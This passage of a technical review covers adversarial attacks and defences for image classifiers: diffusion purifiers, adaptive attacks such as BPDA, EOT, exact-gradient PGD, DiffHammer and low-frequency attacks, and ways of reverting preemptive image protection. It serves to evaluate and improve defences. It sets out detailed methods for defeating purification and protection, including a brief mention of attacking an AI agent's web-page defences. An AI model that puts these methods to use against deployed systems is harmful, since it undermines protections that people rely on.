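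| Denoising steps | Seconds per image | Clean accuracy, random sampler | Clean accuracy, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.42 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 68.8 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 29.1 | 91.8 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 17.6 | 91.8 |

The deterministic sampler loses less than two points when it takes one step instead of 100, and its accuracy under strong attack hardly changes. With 100 steps it is about 4.6 points less robust than the random sampler, as one would expect if randomness provides some of the protection. (One-step denoising also makes some proofs of robustness affordable.)

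Consistency models learn to make the jump directly. As *DBLP* (2025) explains, such a model learns a function f that gives the same answer at every point on a denoising path:

f(xₜ, t) = f(xₛ, s) for all times t and s on the path.

The path ends at an almost noise-free image, so f can produce that image directly from any noise level. *DBLP* uses this to build a purifier that needs only one or a few steps.

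Faster sampling does not remove the loss of clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' main tests, the large CIFAR-10 classifier was 97.0 per cent accurate without a purifier. DiffPure lowered this by about 4.5 points and ADBM by about 5. On a collection of photographed house numbers, both lowered clean accuracy by between four and five points. The loss was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, where ADBM reduced clean accuracy from 69.5 to 59.6 per cent.

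### Purifying an embedding

Some recent purifiers leave the pixels unchanged. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) works with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives matching images and captions similar embeddings. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a cat" and picking the most similar. *CLIPure* purifies the image's embedding before this comparison.

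Zhang and colleagues estimated image probabilities from CLIP embeddings because pixels gave a poor signal. On 512 ImageNet pictures, even an advanced diffusion model assigned almost the same range of probabilities to attacked images as to clean ones. This casts doubt on the idea behind PixelDefend, that attacked images are recognisably improbable. The probabilities estimated from embeddings separated the two groups far better.

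CLIPure scales the embedding to length 1, then moves it in small steps towards higher probability. One version estimates the probability with a diffusion model trained on embeddings. The other uses the embedding's similarity to the unfinished caption "a photo of a." and needs no generative model, which makes it hundreds or thousands of times faster than purifying pixels. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and colleagues report up to 91.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 71.7 per cent for the best earlier result they cite, and 72.6 per cent on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 59.6 per cent.

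These are the highest figures for any purifier discussed here, but it is hard to see how the simpler version could achieve them. Each of its steps combines the image's embedding with that of the unfinished caption. A class's final score is therefore a weighted sum of its original score and the similarity between its text and the unfinished caption. That similarity is the same for every image, so it contains no information about how a particular image was attacked. The accuracy may be high partly because AutoAttack is ineffective against the purifier, and other attacks would be needed to test this.

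### Repairing the relations between patches

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the best result among recent purifiers that work on pixels. It uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. To fill in a hole in a roll of tape, for example, the model relies mostly on another hole and the area around it. After an attack too faint to see, it relies on distant, unrelated patches instead, and the reconstruction is poor.

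AMRM-Pure therefore changes the received image to make the hidden patches easier to reconstruct:

xₛ = clip(xₛ₋₁ − λ · sign(∇L(xₛ₋₁))).

L is the reconstruction error, λ is the step size, and clipping keeps the total change small. The update is PGD with the sign reversed and a different loss, much like the owner's search in preemptive protection. But the purifier doesn't need a label, because the reconstruction error measures only how well the parts of the image fit together.

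Ideally, the purifier would restore the relations between patches in the clean image, but it has never seen that image. Dou and colleagues argue that lowering the reconstruction error is equivalent to restoring these relations. Their theorem shows only that a low error limits how much the relations can differ from the original ones. In their measurements, however, the error and the difference in relations fell together during purification.

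The strongest version uses a diffusion model for the reconstruction and trains it further with the classifier's loss. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 93.1 per cent on clean images and 62.1 per cent under a strong attack that averages over the purifier's random draws. Accuracy under attack was 55.8 per cent for ADDT (another purifier from 2025), 47.7 per cent for ADBM and 42.2 per cent for DiffPure, although ADBM and DiffPure used a larger classifier.

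The strongest version gained robustness but was slower than DiffPure on small images. With batches of 32 on an A40 graphics processor, it took 29.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.4 for DiffPure. On ImageNet it was faster, at 62.5 seconds compared with 81.5.

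## Attacks designed with the purifier in mind

An attacker who knows the purifier has to fool the purifier and the classifier together. The obvious way to do this is PGD with the gradient of the final loss with respect to the image that enters the purifier. With a diffusion purifier, this gradient is noisy and takes a lot of computation. Early tests used poor substitutes for the gradient and overestimated robustness, in one case by more than 50 percentage points.

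### Why the gradient is hard to get

To compute a gradient, software runs a network forwards, stores the intermediate results, and then works backwards through them. DiffPure passes the image through a large network 100 times, so storing these results takes a lot of memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the gradient can vanish or explode over so many steps. The purifier also draws fresh noise on every run, so a gradient from one run is computed for noise that later runs won't repeat.

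Computing time is the other constraint. The attack that Li and colleagues used on DiffPure takes 200 PGD steps, averages 20 runs at each step, and uses 100 denoising steps in each run. That makes 400,000 passes through the denoising network for a single image. Most testers therefore use 512 images or fewer instead of all 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. With 512 images and accuracy near 50 per cent, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points.

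### A stand-in for the purifier's gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the cheapest remedy in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the image through the real purifier g, but replaces the purifier with something simpler when computing the gradient. The usual replacement is a function that leaves the image unchanged:

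∇ₓL(g(x), y) ≈ ∇_z L(z, y), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the unpurified one. This helps when purification includes a step with no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. It works well if a small change to the purifier's input produces roughly the same change in its output.

Otherwise, BPDA can fail, as it does in the two-pixel example. It uses the classifier's own slopes, 3 and −4, so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, and the averaging purifier cancels the two changes. The exact slope after purification is −0.5 for each pixel, so the attacker should raise both, which flips image B.

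Diffusion purifiers also violate BPDA's assumption. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that, unlike simple filters, they make strong, structured changes even to clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Lee and Kim compared BPDA with attacks that differentiate through the purifier. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Purifier | BPDA | Purifier's own gradient |
|---|---|---|
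| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| GDMP, the guided variant of DiffPure | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP, which takes a few small steps towards more probable images | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO, which predicts each pixel's clean colour | 47.2 | 0.0 |

BPDA can also make a bad design choice look harmless. GDMP steers denoising towards the received image. Lee and Kim tested it without steering and with steering based on similarity in either pixel values or image structure. Under BPDA, all three versions had accuracy between 74.0 and 75.6 per cent. With the better gradients, accuracy was 38.4 per cent without steering, 24.1 per cent with pixel values and 6.9 per cent with image structure. The image-structure version had the highest clean accuracy, at 93.8 per cent, so a designer who relied on BPDA would probably have chosen it.

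### Averaging over random runs

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness. The attacker purifies the same image N times with different draws and averages the gradients:

(1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(gₙ(x), y).

Suppose five runs give slopes of +0.9, −0.6, +1.2, −0.8 and +0.3 for one pixel. The average is +0.2, so the attacker raises the pixel. Using only one of the two runs with negative slopes, the attacker would have wrongly lowered it.

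More generally, suppose the true average slope is 0.2 and the slopes from individual runs follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging N runs divides the standard deviation by √N. The last column shows the fraction of the largest possible increase in loss that the attacker gets from one step if every pixel has a slope of this size.

| Runs averaged | Remaining scatter | Chance of the right sign | Share of the best increase |
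|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 58% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 81% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 98% | 95% |

PGD partly averages out the randomness across its steps, because each step uses new draws. With few runs and few steps, evaluators can still mistake noise in the gradient for robustness.

### Differentiating the whole chain

Testers have used three ways to get a gradient through the denoising steps without running out of memory.

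The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure, solves a second equation to recover the gradient without storing the intermediate results. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim found that the method failed on SODEF, a defence that uses a similar kind of equation but no diffusion model. The classifier alone had 53.7 per cent robust accuracy. With SODEF added, robust accuracy was 57.8 per cent when the attack used the adjoint method but 49.3 per cent when it used exact gradients, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

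Lee and Kim attack DiffPure with their own method, a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through this shortened chain and tests the resulting adversarial image on the full purifier. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.8 per cent when the surrogate chain had 20 steps, 50.1 per cent with ten and 62.9 per cent with four, so a chain that is too short overstates the purifier's robustness.

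Checkpointing gives the exact gradient. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step, then recomputes the network's internal results one step at a time, working backward from the last. This takes more time but far less memory.

### How DiffPure's score fell

The best-known figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 all use a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| | Nie and colleagues | Lee and Kim | Li and colleagues |
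|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 71.29 ± 0.55 | 51.13 ± 0.87 | 45.83 ± 1.27 |
| Attack | AutoAttack with EOT | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs per step | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs per step |
| Gradient | Adjoint method | Shortened chain | Exact, by checkpointing |
| Images | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Repetitions | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Lee and Kim changed both the gradient and the attack. Their tests on the smaller WideResNet-28-10, together with the original result for that network, separate the two effects:

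| Robust accuracy (%) | Adjoint method | Shortened chain |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.6 | 63.6 |
| PGD | 74.4 | 46.8 |

Using better gradients alone lowered accuracy by 7 points, and switching to PGD alone raised it by nearly 4. Doing both lowered it by almost 24, so PGD was the stronger attack only with the better gradients.

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack when Li and colleagues tested both on a faster, five-step version of DiffPure, using exact gradients and 20 runs per step. The defence's accuracy was 62.7 per cent under AutoAttack and 42.2 per cent under PGD. Li and colleagues suspect that a random defence makes progress appear to stall when it hasn't, so AutoAttack's automatic adjustment sets the wrong step size.

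The further fall to 45.83 per cent came from replacing the shortened chain with exact gradients, since the numbers of PGD steps and runs stayed the same. An earlier test with exact gradients had still measured 53.52 per cent because, according to Li and colleagues, it used too few steps or runs. Doubling the number of runs to 40 gave 45.64 per cent and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16, so more computing of the same kind no longer helped. The choice of images could account for part of the 5.3-point drop from Lee and Kim's figure, but the earlier drop of 20 points is far too large to explain that way.

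*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also replaced AutoAttack with PGD and used exact gradients, and found that DiffPure and GDMP performed worse than their original papers reported.

### Scoring a defence that gives different answers

With a random purifier, a classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the measured robust accuracy depends on how testers count repeated runs. Suppose an attacked image has a fixed chance of being mislabeled each time it is purified, and every wrong run gives the same wrong label. The table shows the chance that the image counts as correctly labeled under three counting rules.

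| Chance of failure per run | One try | All of ten tries | Majority vote of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

Most early papers purified the final attacked image once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too lenient when an attacker can resubmit the same image and needs to succeed only once, for example to log in to an account. They count an image as robust only if it survives all ten runs. In their tests of DiffPure, 46.3 per cent of the attacked images failed on some of the ten runs but not on others, so the choice of scoring makes a large difference.

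A worst-of-ten score also counts mistakes that an attack did not cause. DiffPure classified clean images correctly in 91.0 per cent of individual runs, but it classified only 76.6 per cent of the images correctly in all ten runs. A worst-of-ten robust accuracy is best compared with the 76.6 per cent figure.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, point out that even a limit of ten tries is optimistic for a spam filter, where attackers can keep trying. They recommend that the service purify each image several times and take a majority vote. This makes a lucky run less useful to the attacker, but it multiplies the computation needed for purification and doesn't help with an image that is misclassified in most runs. Lee and Kim likewise found that combining several runs raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same.

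### If the attacker knows the random draws

When Liu and Wei used the same random draws for the attack and the test, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7 per cent. When the attacker did not know the draws, accuracy was 71.9 per cent, and averaging gradients over many runs lowered it only to 59.3 per cent. On ImageNet at 4/255, where they used BPDA, accuracy was 63.7 per cent with unknown draws, 59.0 per cent when they also averaged gradients, and 29.5 per cent with known draws. They also cite another group's test with known draws, in which DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.8 per cent.

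They regard EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against an average of many purifiers but one particular purifier then processes the image. They measured the cosine similarity between the attack and the best attack for the draws used in the test, and averaging raised it only from 0.08 to 0.17.

A weakly aligned attack can fail completely because dangerous directions are rare. Liu and Wei took a successful attack on a bare classifier and gradually turned it towards a random direction, keeping its size the same. Accuracy changed abruptly. For a typical image, most of the change happened within about a tenth of the range between the two directions. They describe the dangerous directions as a cap on a sphere, where an attack pointing just outside the cap does almost nothing.

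Knowing the draws can only help an attacker on a single try, so the result with known draws indicates how much further a better attack might lower the ordinary score. Li and colleagues measured 45.8 per cent in a somewhat different setup, which is already closer to the known-draws result than the 59.3 per cent Liu and Wei measured with averaging.

### Stronger attacks since 2024

Averaging gradients over a purifier's runs works best if most runs share a weakness. Suppose one perturbation fools 60 per cent of the runs and a nearly opposite one fools the rest. The averaged gradient can lead to a perturbation that fools neither group, whereas an attacker who ignored the smaller group would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma and prove that it can occur when the best attacks on two groups are far enough apart.

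The DiffHammer attack repeats two steps. It first estimates how likely each purification run is to belong to the largest group of runs that a single perturbation could fool. It then updates the image, giving more weight to gradients from the runs most likely to be in that group. To save time, it combines the classifier's gradients from all ten runs and backpropagates the result through one representative run. This is about ten times faster than backpropagating through all ten and only slightly less effective.

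On 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, DiffPure's average accuracy over ten runs was 52.7 per cent under PGD and 42.5 per cent under DiffHammer. Its worst-of-ten accuracy was 31.1 per cent under PGD and 22.7 per cent under DiffHammer. GDMP's worst-of-ten accuracy was 36.9 per cent under PGD and 27.5 per cent under DiffHammer.

Kassis and colleagues think that the main problem was faulty gradient code. Among the errors they describe are:

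- Rounding could make the denoiser run at slightly different times on the way back than on the way forward.
- In purifiers that steer towards the received image, earlier code left out the gradient that flows through the steering.
- Testers averaged too few runs because standard attack software processed them one at a time.

After fixing these errors, Kassis and colleagues ran a standard attack on 256 images and scored it by the worst of ten runs. Accuracy was 17.2 per cent for DiffPure and 7.0 for GDMP. The corresponding PGD results in *DiffHammer* were 31.1 for DiffPure and 36.9 for GDMP. (Kassis and colleagues' table appears to have swapped these two figures.) With a majority vote over ten runs, accuracy was 39.5 per cent for DiffPure and 16.8 for GDMP.

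Kassis and colleagues also reran DiffHammer with the corrected gradients and concluded that its selective weighting was unnecessary. On GDMP, it did clearly worse than the standard attack under majority voting, leaving accuracy at 25.4 per cent. But on DiffPure, it lowered worst-of-ten accuracy to 10.2 per cent, 7 points lower than the standard attack did. They attributed this to chance, but 7 points is 18 of the 256 images, which is rather a lot for chance alone. The weighting may help against some purifiers and weaken the attack against others.

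Their theoretical argument is that an exact gradient lets the attacker steer the denoiser, so that the purifier itself produces an image the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes this as changing the denoiser's parameters, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The argument is a reason not to assume that a diffusion model will always return a harmless natural image, but it doesn't predict how often an attack within a given budget will succeed.

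Kassis and colleagues then replaced the usual limit on the change to each pixel with a limit on a measure of how different two images look. Ordinary attacks adjust each pixel separately, which often produces grainy changes that the purifier's noise can mask. Their low-frequency attack also passes the image through a series of smoothing filters and optimises the filter weights separately for each pixel, so that neighbouring pixels change together. Even with a majority vote over 128 runs, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.1 per cent and GDMP's at most 0.4. On ImageNet, neither purifier exceeded 0.4 per cent with eight votes. These results aren't comparable with those at 8/255, but they show that a purifier's noise offers little protection against broad, smooth changes.

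### How the defenders have responded

Adding more noise is the simplest response. Li and colleagues did this by raising the stopping time t\* from 0.1 to 0.15 in a fast five-step version of DiffPure. Robust accuracy rose from 42.2 to 49.0 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4 to 87.9 per cent.

Lee and Kim instead purify the image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combine ten such runs. This achieved 56.9 per cent robust accuracy with WideResNet-70-16. The full process was too long to differentiate, so they tried six shortened versions and reported the most damaging. On the smaller classifier, robust accuracy ranged from 55.8 to 62.7 per cent depending on the version. An exact gradient might lower accuracy further, as it did for DiffPure.

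More recent purifiers change the model itself. Among those that work on pixels, AMRM-Pure has the highest robust accuracy, at 62.1 per cent compared with 47.7 for ADBM, but outside researchers have had little time to look for better attacks on it. CLIPure's 91.1 per cent was measured with AutoAttack, which greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness.

*TARO* (2026) addresses the low-frequency attack directly. In its tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0 per cent, while the TARO purifier remained substantially more robust. The attack required so much computation that the test used only 64 images, repeated three times, and averaged 20 runs per step, compared with the 128 that Kassis and colleagues had used.

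### Compared with adversarial training

Purification still trails adversarial training at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The leading adversarially trained classifier on RobustBench keeps 73.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 12 points more than AMRM-Pure keeps under its strongest reported test. AutoAttack suits classifiers without randomness, whereas PGD with averaging is usually a harder test for purifiers. A classifier without randomness also gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image.

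The results on larger photographs are less consistent. On ImageNet at 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 42.2 per cent robust accuracy for their eight-round purifier and 39.1 for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. But they could run only 20 PGD steps, a tenth of the number they used on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, also at 4/255, Li and colleagues measured 25.2 per cent for ADBM and 50.3 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with equal clean accuracy.

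Purification does much better when the attack differs from the one the defenders trained against. Li and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 defences under L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Both trained defences in the table used only L-infinity attacks in training. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1 | L1, 12 |
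|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison | 70.7 | 29.0 | 8.5 |
| DiffPure, five-step version | 42.2 | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| ADBM | 47.7 | 63.3 | 49.6 |

Purifiers also hold up well against attackers who have no gradients for the defended system. Li and colleagues tried three attacks that query the system and one that transfers perturbations from the undefended classifier, all at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. ADBM's accuracy stayed between 90.4 and 91.5 per cent, close to its clean accuracy of 91.9. The same adversarially trained classifier scored between 76.3 and 90.3 per cent. ADBM did better partly because the attackers neither designed their attacks around the purifier nor averaged over its random outputs.

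## Attacks designed with the preemptive protection in mind

An attacker who knows that an image is protected can search near the robustified image for one that the classifier mislabels, or first try to recover the original and attack from there.

### Attacking the protected image as it is

The first approach needs no new technique. There is no purifier to differentiate through and usually no randomness to average over, so an attacker who has the classifier can compute exact gradients. A strong ordinary attack around xᵣ is therefore already the relevant test. (A proof that no change within ε can succeed would make even this test unnecessary.)

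Knowledge of the defence can still help the attacker choose a method. For example, Moon and colleagues' search prepares each image against PGD, so AutoAttack is the better choice. Wang and colleagues say that the only feasible adaptive strategy is to remove the protective change, but this overlooks the simpler option of choosing a different attack.

Flat regions of the loss, which Moon and colleagues' search tends to produce, are the main reason to distrust such a test. A flat loss may mean that the image is safe, or only that the gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to move. Suppose the loss for a single pixel is level between 0.45 and 0.58 and rises steeply above 0.58. An attacker at 0.5 with a budget of 0.1 could succeed by moving to 0.6, but couldn't tell this from the slope at 0.5. PGD can still work when the slope is very small because it uses only the slope's sign, but it can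 move the wrong way if the sign changes further out.

If a defence hides gradients, attacks that don't use gradients should do unusually well. Wang and colleagues ran several attacks on a WideResNet-94-16 at 8/255, and their results allow a rough check for this. Square Attack and MCG only query the classifier. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | No protection | Moon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
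|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 77.1 | 84.5 | 88.1 |
| Square Attack | 77.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 |
| MCG | 76.9 | 83.3 | 87.7 |
| AutoAttack | 74.0 | 82.2 | 86.3 |

Without protection, PGD and the two query attacks were almost equally strong. With Moon and colleagues' protection, MCG did 1.2 points better than PGD, a mild sign that the gradients had become less useful. AutoAttack was still the strongest attack in every column, so hidden gradients probably explain little of the improvement.

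The same tests include an attack labelled "adaptive", which combines BPDA with averaging over 20 runs. Under this attack, accuracy on images protected by Wang and colleagues' method was 87.7 per cent. The attack was designed for purifiers with random components, but the target here has neither a purifier nor randomness, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who knows about preemption.

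### Reconstructing the original

Moon and colleagues test the second approach by running their own search in reverse. The attacker knows the classifier and all the settings but has only the robustified image:

1. Start from xᵣ and record its label.
2. Attack the current image with 20 PGD steps, as the owner did.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, and move the current image in the direction that raises the loss.
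4. If the image is now further than δ from xᵣ, return it to the nearest point within that distance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 rounds, then run an ordinary attack on the resulting estimate of the original.

In the two-pixel example, the attacker can undo the owner's move exactly because a linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere. An ordinary attack from the recovered original then flips B's label.

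A neural network's slopes vary from place to place, so it is less clear how to recover the original. Moon and colleagues found that the reconstruction was accurate if the owner's search had started from the original. If it had started from a random point within δ, about 80 per cent of the reconstructions ended up near the edge of the allowed region around the original. They measured this on CIFAR-10 with both L2 budgets at 0.5, so those reconstructions were about 0.5 from the originals. Adding an attack of 0.125 at right angles to that error would increase the distance to about 0.515 and take the image outside the region.

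### When a successful attack counts as a failure

Moon and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the wrong label and the attacked image lies within ε of the original. A wrong label therefore doesn't count against the protection if the attacked image is even slightly more than ε from the original, which the attacker has never seen and the owner has thrown away.

The condition is especially hard to meet under the L-infinity norm, because a single pixel value over the limit disqualifies the whole image. If an attacker keeps each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image within the limit with 99.9 per cent probability, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are within the limit is only 4.6 per cent. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the chance is practically zero.

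Moon and colleagues tried final attack budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels and reported the lowest resulting accuracy. Even with 2 levels, the attack fails if the reconstruction already differs from the original by more than 6 levels at any pixel that the attack pushes further away.

No attack met this condition. With standard adversarial training, white-box accuracy equalled clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 (86.72 per cent at 8/255) and ImageNet (56.24 per cent at 4/255). Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks failed because the images were outside the allowed region, and attribute this partly to the L-infinity norm.

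The grey-box result of 81.70 per cent is the more cautious figure to use for CIFAR-10. Ordinary AutoAttack, which ignores the protection, fooled the classifier on about 500 of the 10,000 images. Those attacked images differed by at most 8 levels from the protected copies, the only copies available. An attacker who knows about the protection can run the same attack, so that knowledge can't make the images safer.

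The reconstruction attack is a more useful test under the L2 norm, where small errors elsewhere can offset a large error at one pixel. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with equal budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. The smoothed classifiers were tested against a version of PGD with ten restarts, and the others against AutoAttack.

| Classifier | No protection | Attack near protected image | Reconstruct, then attack |
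|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 71.21 | 83.56 | 79.48 |
| CIFAR-10, preemptively robust training | – | 89.32 | 80.79 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed | 53.01 | 89.98 | 80.71 |
| ImageNet, standard adversarial training | 27.58 | 43.32 | 37.49 |
| ImageNet, preemptively robust training | – | 43.60 | 47.54 |
| ImageNet, smoothed | 8.61 | 57.24 | 67.72 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack was stronger against all three classifiers when the attacker first tried to reconstruct the original image. The apparent advantage of preemptively robust training over standard training also shrank, from 5.8 points when the attacker worked near the protected image to 1.3 points with reconstruction.

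On ImageNet, reconstruction helped against only one of the three classifiers. An informed attacker can use either approach, so the lower of the two figures for each classifier is the better estimate of accuracy against such an attacker. With standard training, the lower figure is still higher than the accuracy on unprotected images, by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on ImageNet. An attacker who tried both approaches on every image might do better than with either alone.

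### Protecting the image a second time

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler attack, called Preemptive Reversion. The attacker applies the owner's protection to the already protected image, measures the change, and subtracts it:

x̃ = xᵣ − (D(xᵣ) − xᵣ) = 2xᵣ − D(xᵣ).

D is the owner's protective procedure and x̃ is the estimated original. The method relies on a second application of D changing the image in nearly the same way as the first. If the owner raised a pixel from 120 to 128, a second application would raise it to 136, and subtracting that increase of 8 from 128 gives the original 120.

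The estimate can go wrong in two ways. The first application of the protection can raise a pixel from 250 only to 255, and the second can't raise it further, so the attacker would leave it at 255. If the first application raises a pixel from 120 to 128 and the second lowers it back to 120, the attacker's estimate is 136, twice as far from the original as the protected value.

Wang and colleagues tested reversion on three protective methods, using AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the surrogate and all the settings. Without protection, the target had 93.9 per cent clean accuracy and 74.0 per cent robust accuracy.

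| Protection, two-round version | Clean, protected | Clean, reverted | Robust, protected | Robust, reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadversarial changes | 93.1 | 93.6 | 77.1 | 75.1 |
| Moon and colleagues | 92.8 | 93.6 | 80.5 | 73.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 95.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 76.2 |

With all three methods, reversion moved clean accuracy back towards the figure for unprotected images, which suggests that it partly recovered the originals. Robust accuracy measures more directly how much protection was lost. Reversion cut the advantage of Wang and colleagues' method over no protection from 12.3 points to 2.2, a loss of more than four-fifths, though they emphasise the advantage that remains. It removed all of the gain from the shortened version of Moon and colleagues' method. The comparison does not include the full 100-round version, which had 82.2 per cent robust accuracy before reversion.

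The attacker appears to have more freedom here than in the grey-box tests. Reversion can change a pixel by 8 levels, and the attack can then change it by another 8, so each pixel in the final image may differ from the protected copy by up to 16 levels. Preemption can't guarantee anything against such an attacker. The result is most relevant if small changes to the protected copy would go unnoticed, or if nobody has that copy to compare with.

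### How much depends on secrecy

Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have full knowledge of the surrogate. They also tested an attacker who knows only the surrogate's design and trains a substitute on the same data, and one who knows nothing about it. They report that in both cases reversion distorted the image without cancelling the protection.

A short calculation shows why a substitute can fail. Let r₁ be the owner's change and r₂ the attacker's estimate of it, with equal L2 lengths and an angle θ between them. The reverted image's squared distance from the original is then

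‖r₁ − r₂‖² = 2(1 − cos θ) · ‖r₁‖².

This is smaller than the protected image's own squared distance, ‖r₁‖², only if the cosine is greater than 0.5. Below 0.5, subtracting the substitute's whole change is worse than doing nothing, although Wang and colleagues say that a substitute with a positive but imperfect cosine clearly improves on doing nothing. In their measurements, the gradients of three adversarially trained networks had cosines of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.49 with those of one target. Gradients are not complete protective changes, but these figures suggest that subtracting a substitute's whole change would often make the estimate worse.

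An attacker could subtract only part of r₂. If its cosine with the owner's change is 0.49, the best choice is to subtract 49 per cent of it, which reduces the distance from the original by about 13 per cent. An attacker could also average the changes from ten substitutes. Subtracting the right multiple of that average would reduce the distance by about a quarter if each change had a cosine of 0.49 with the owner's change and with every other substitute's. Wang and colleagues did not test either variation.

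The attacker may not need the surrogate's weights or gradients, because the formula for reversion requires only D(xᵣ), the output of the protective software. If many people use the same phone app, an attacker can install it and run it on the protected photograph. Hiding the network inside the app doesn't prevent this unless each user has a different surrogate or the app refuses images that it has already protected.

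Public surrogates create a similar problem. Wang and colleagues used one in their tests, but argue that an attacker would struggle to identify the exact network, preprocessing and settings without repeatedly querying the service. An attacker who has a copy of the target classifier could instead try each likely combination offline and keep any attacked image that the copy mislabels.

A private surrogate is safer, and Wang and colleagues found that a small network was enough, so training one takes less compute. But the owner can't replace the surrogate used on pictures that are already public, so if it leaks, an attacker can revert all of them.

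Secrecy offers even less protection in Moon and colleagues' setting because the owner computes the protective change on the target classifier. An attacker who can use the classifier's gradients already has the network needed to repeat the search for that change, and lacks only the original image and any random starting point.

The sharpening filter that Liang and Pun use has no hidden network either, and its only setting is a strength α. It strengthens fine patterns and never weakens any pattern, so a reverse filter can undo it without amplifying small errors. At α = 0.1, for example, sharpening multiplies the contrast of alternating one-pixel stripes by 2.2, and the reverse filter divides it by 2.2. An attacker who knew α could recover the original almost exactly, apart from rounding and pixels that sharpening had pushed to black or white.

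Defences that act after the attack have proved fragile when they rely on secrecy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested transformations that an AI agent applies to web pages before interpreting them. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0 per cent against attackers who did not know about the transformation and 8.3 per cent against those who did. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is much larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

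### Whether the protection survives handling

A protected photograph may be compressed, resized or edited before an attacker receives it, which can weaken the protection. For example, suppose an image is shrunk by averaging neighbouring pixels. If the protection raised one pixel by 8 levels and lowered its neighbour by 8, the changes cancel, but if it raised both by 8, the change remains.

Wang and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 50 and DiffPure at t\* = 0.1 to protected images and concluded that neither reversed the protection. They counted a reversal as successful only if robust accuracy fell to the unprotected level and the image also looked more like the original. This is a sensible way to identify true reversals, but it would miss a transformation that threatens the owner by making the image easy to attack without restoring the original.

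Their theoretical argument that purifiers can't remove protection also has a mistake. It considers a purifier P that shrinks the difference between any two images by at least a factor κ < 1, and claims that

‖P(x + r) − x‖ ≥ (1 − κ) · ‖r‖ − ‖P(x) − x‖,

where r is the protective change. Take a purifier that leaves the original x unchanged and shrinks every difference from it to a tenth. It would leave a tenth of the protective change, but the inequality claims that at least nine-tenths would remain.

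Liu and Wei's measurements suggest that diffusion purifiers could remove much of the protection, since the purifiers shrank small random differences to between 20 and 28 per cent of their original size. Protective changes may survive better if they resemble natural features, which purifiers tend to preserve. But purification changes images by much more than the usual attack budget allows, so an attacker who must stay within that budget could not use it.

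Wang and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge protected images after sharpening, compression, and increases in brightness or contrast. The participants said 6 of 100 protected images looked worse than the originals, compared with 20 of 100 images altered by PGD. This supports the claim that the protection is hard to see, but the researchers did not measure whether the protection still worked after these edits.

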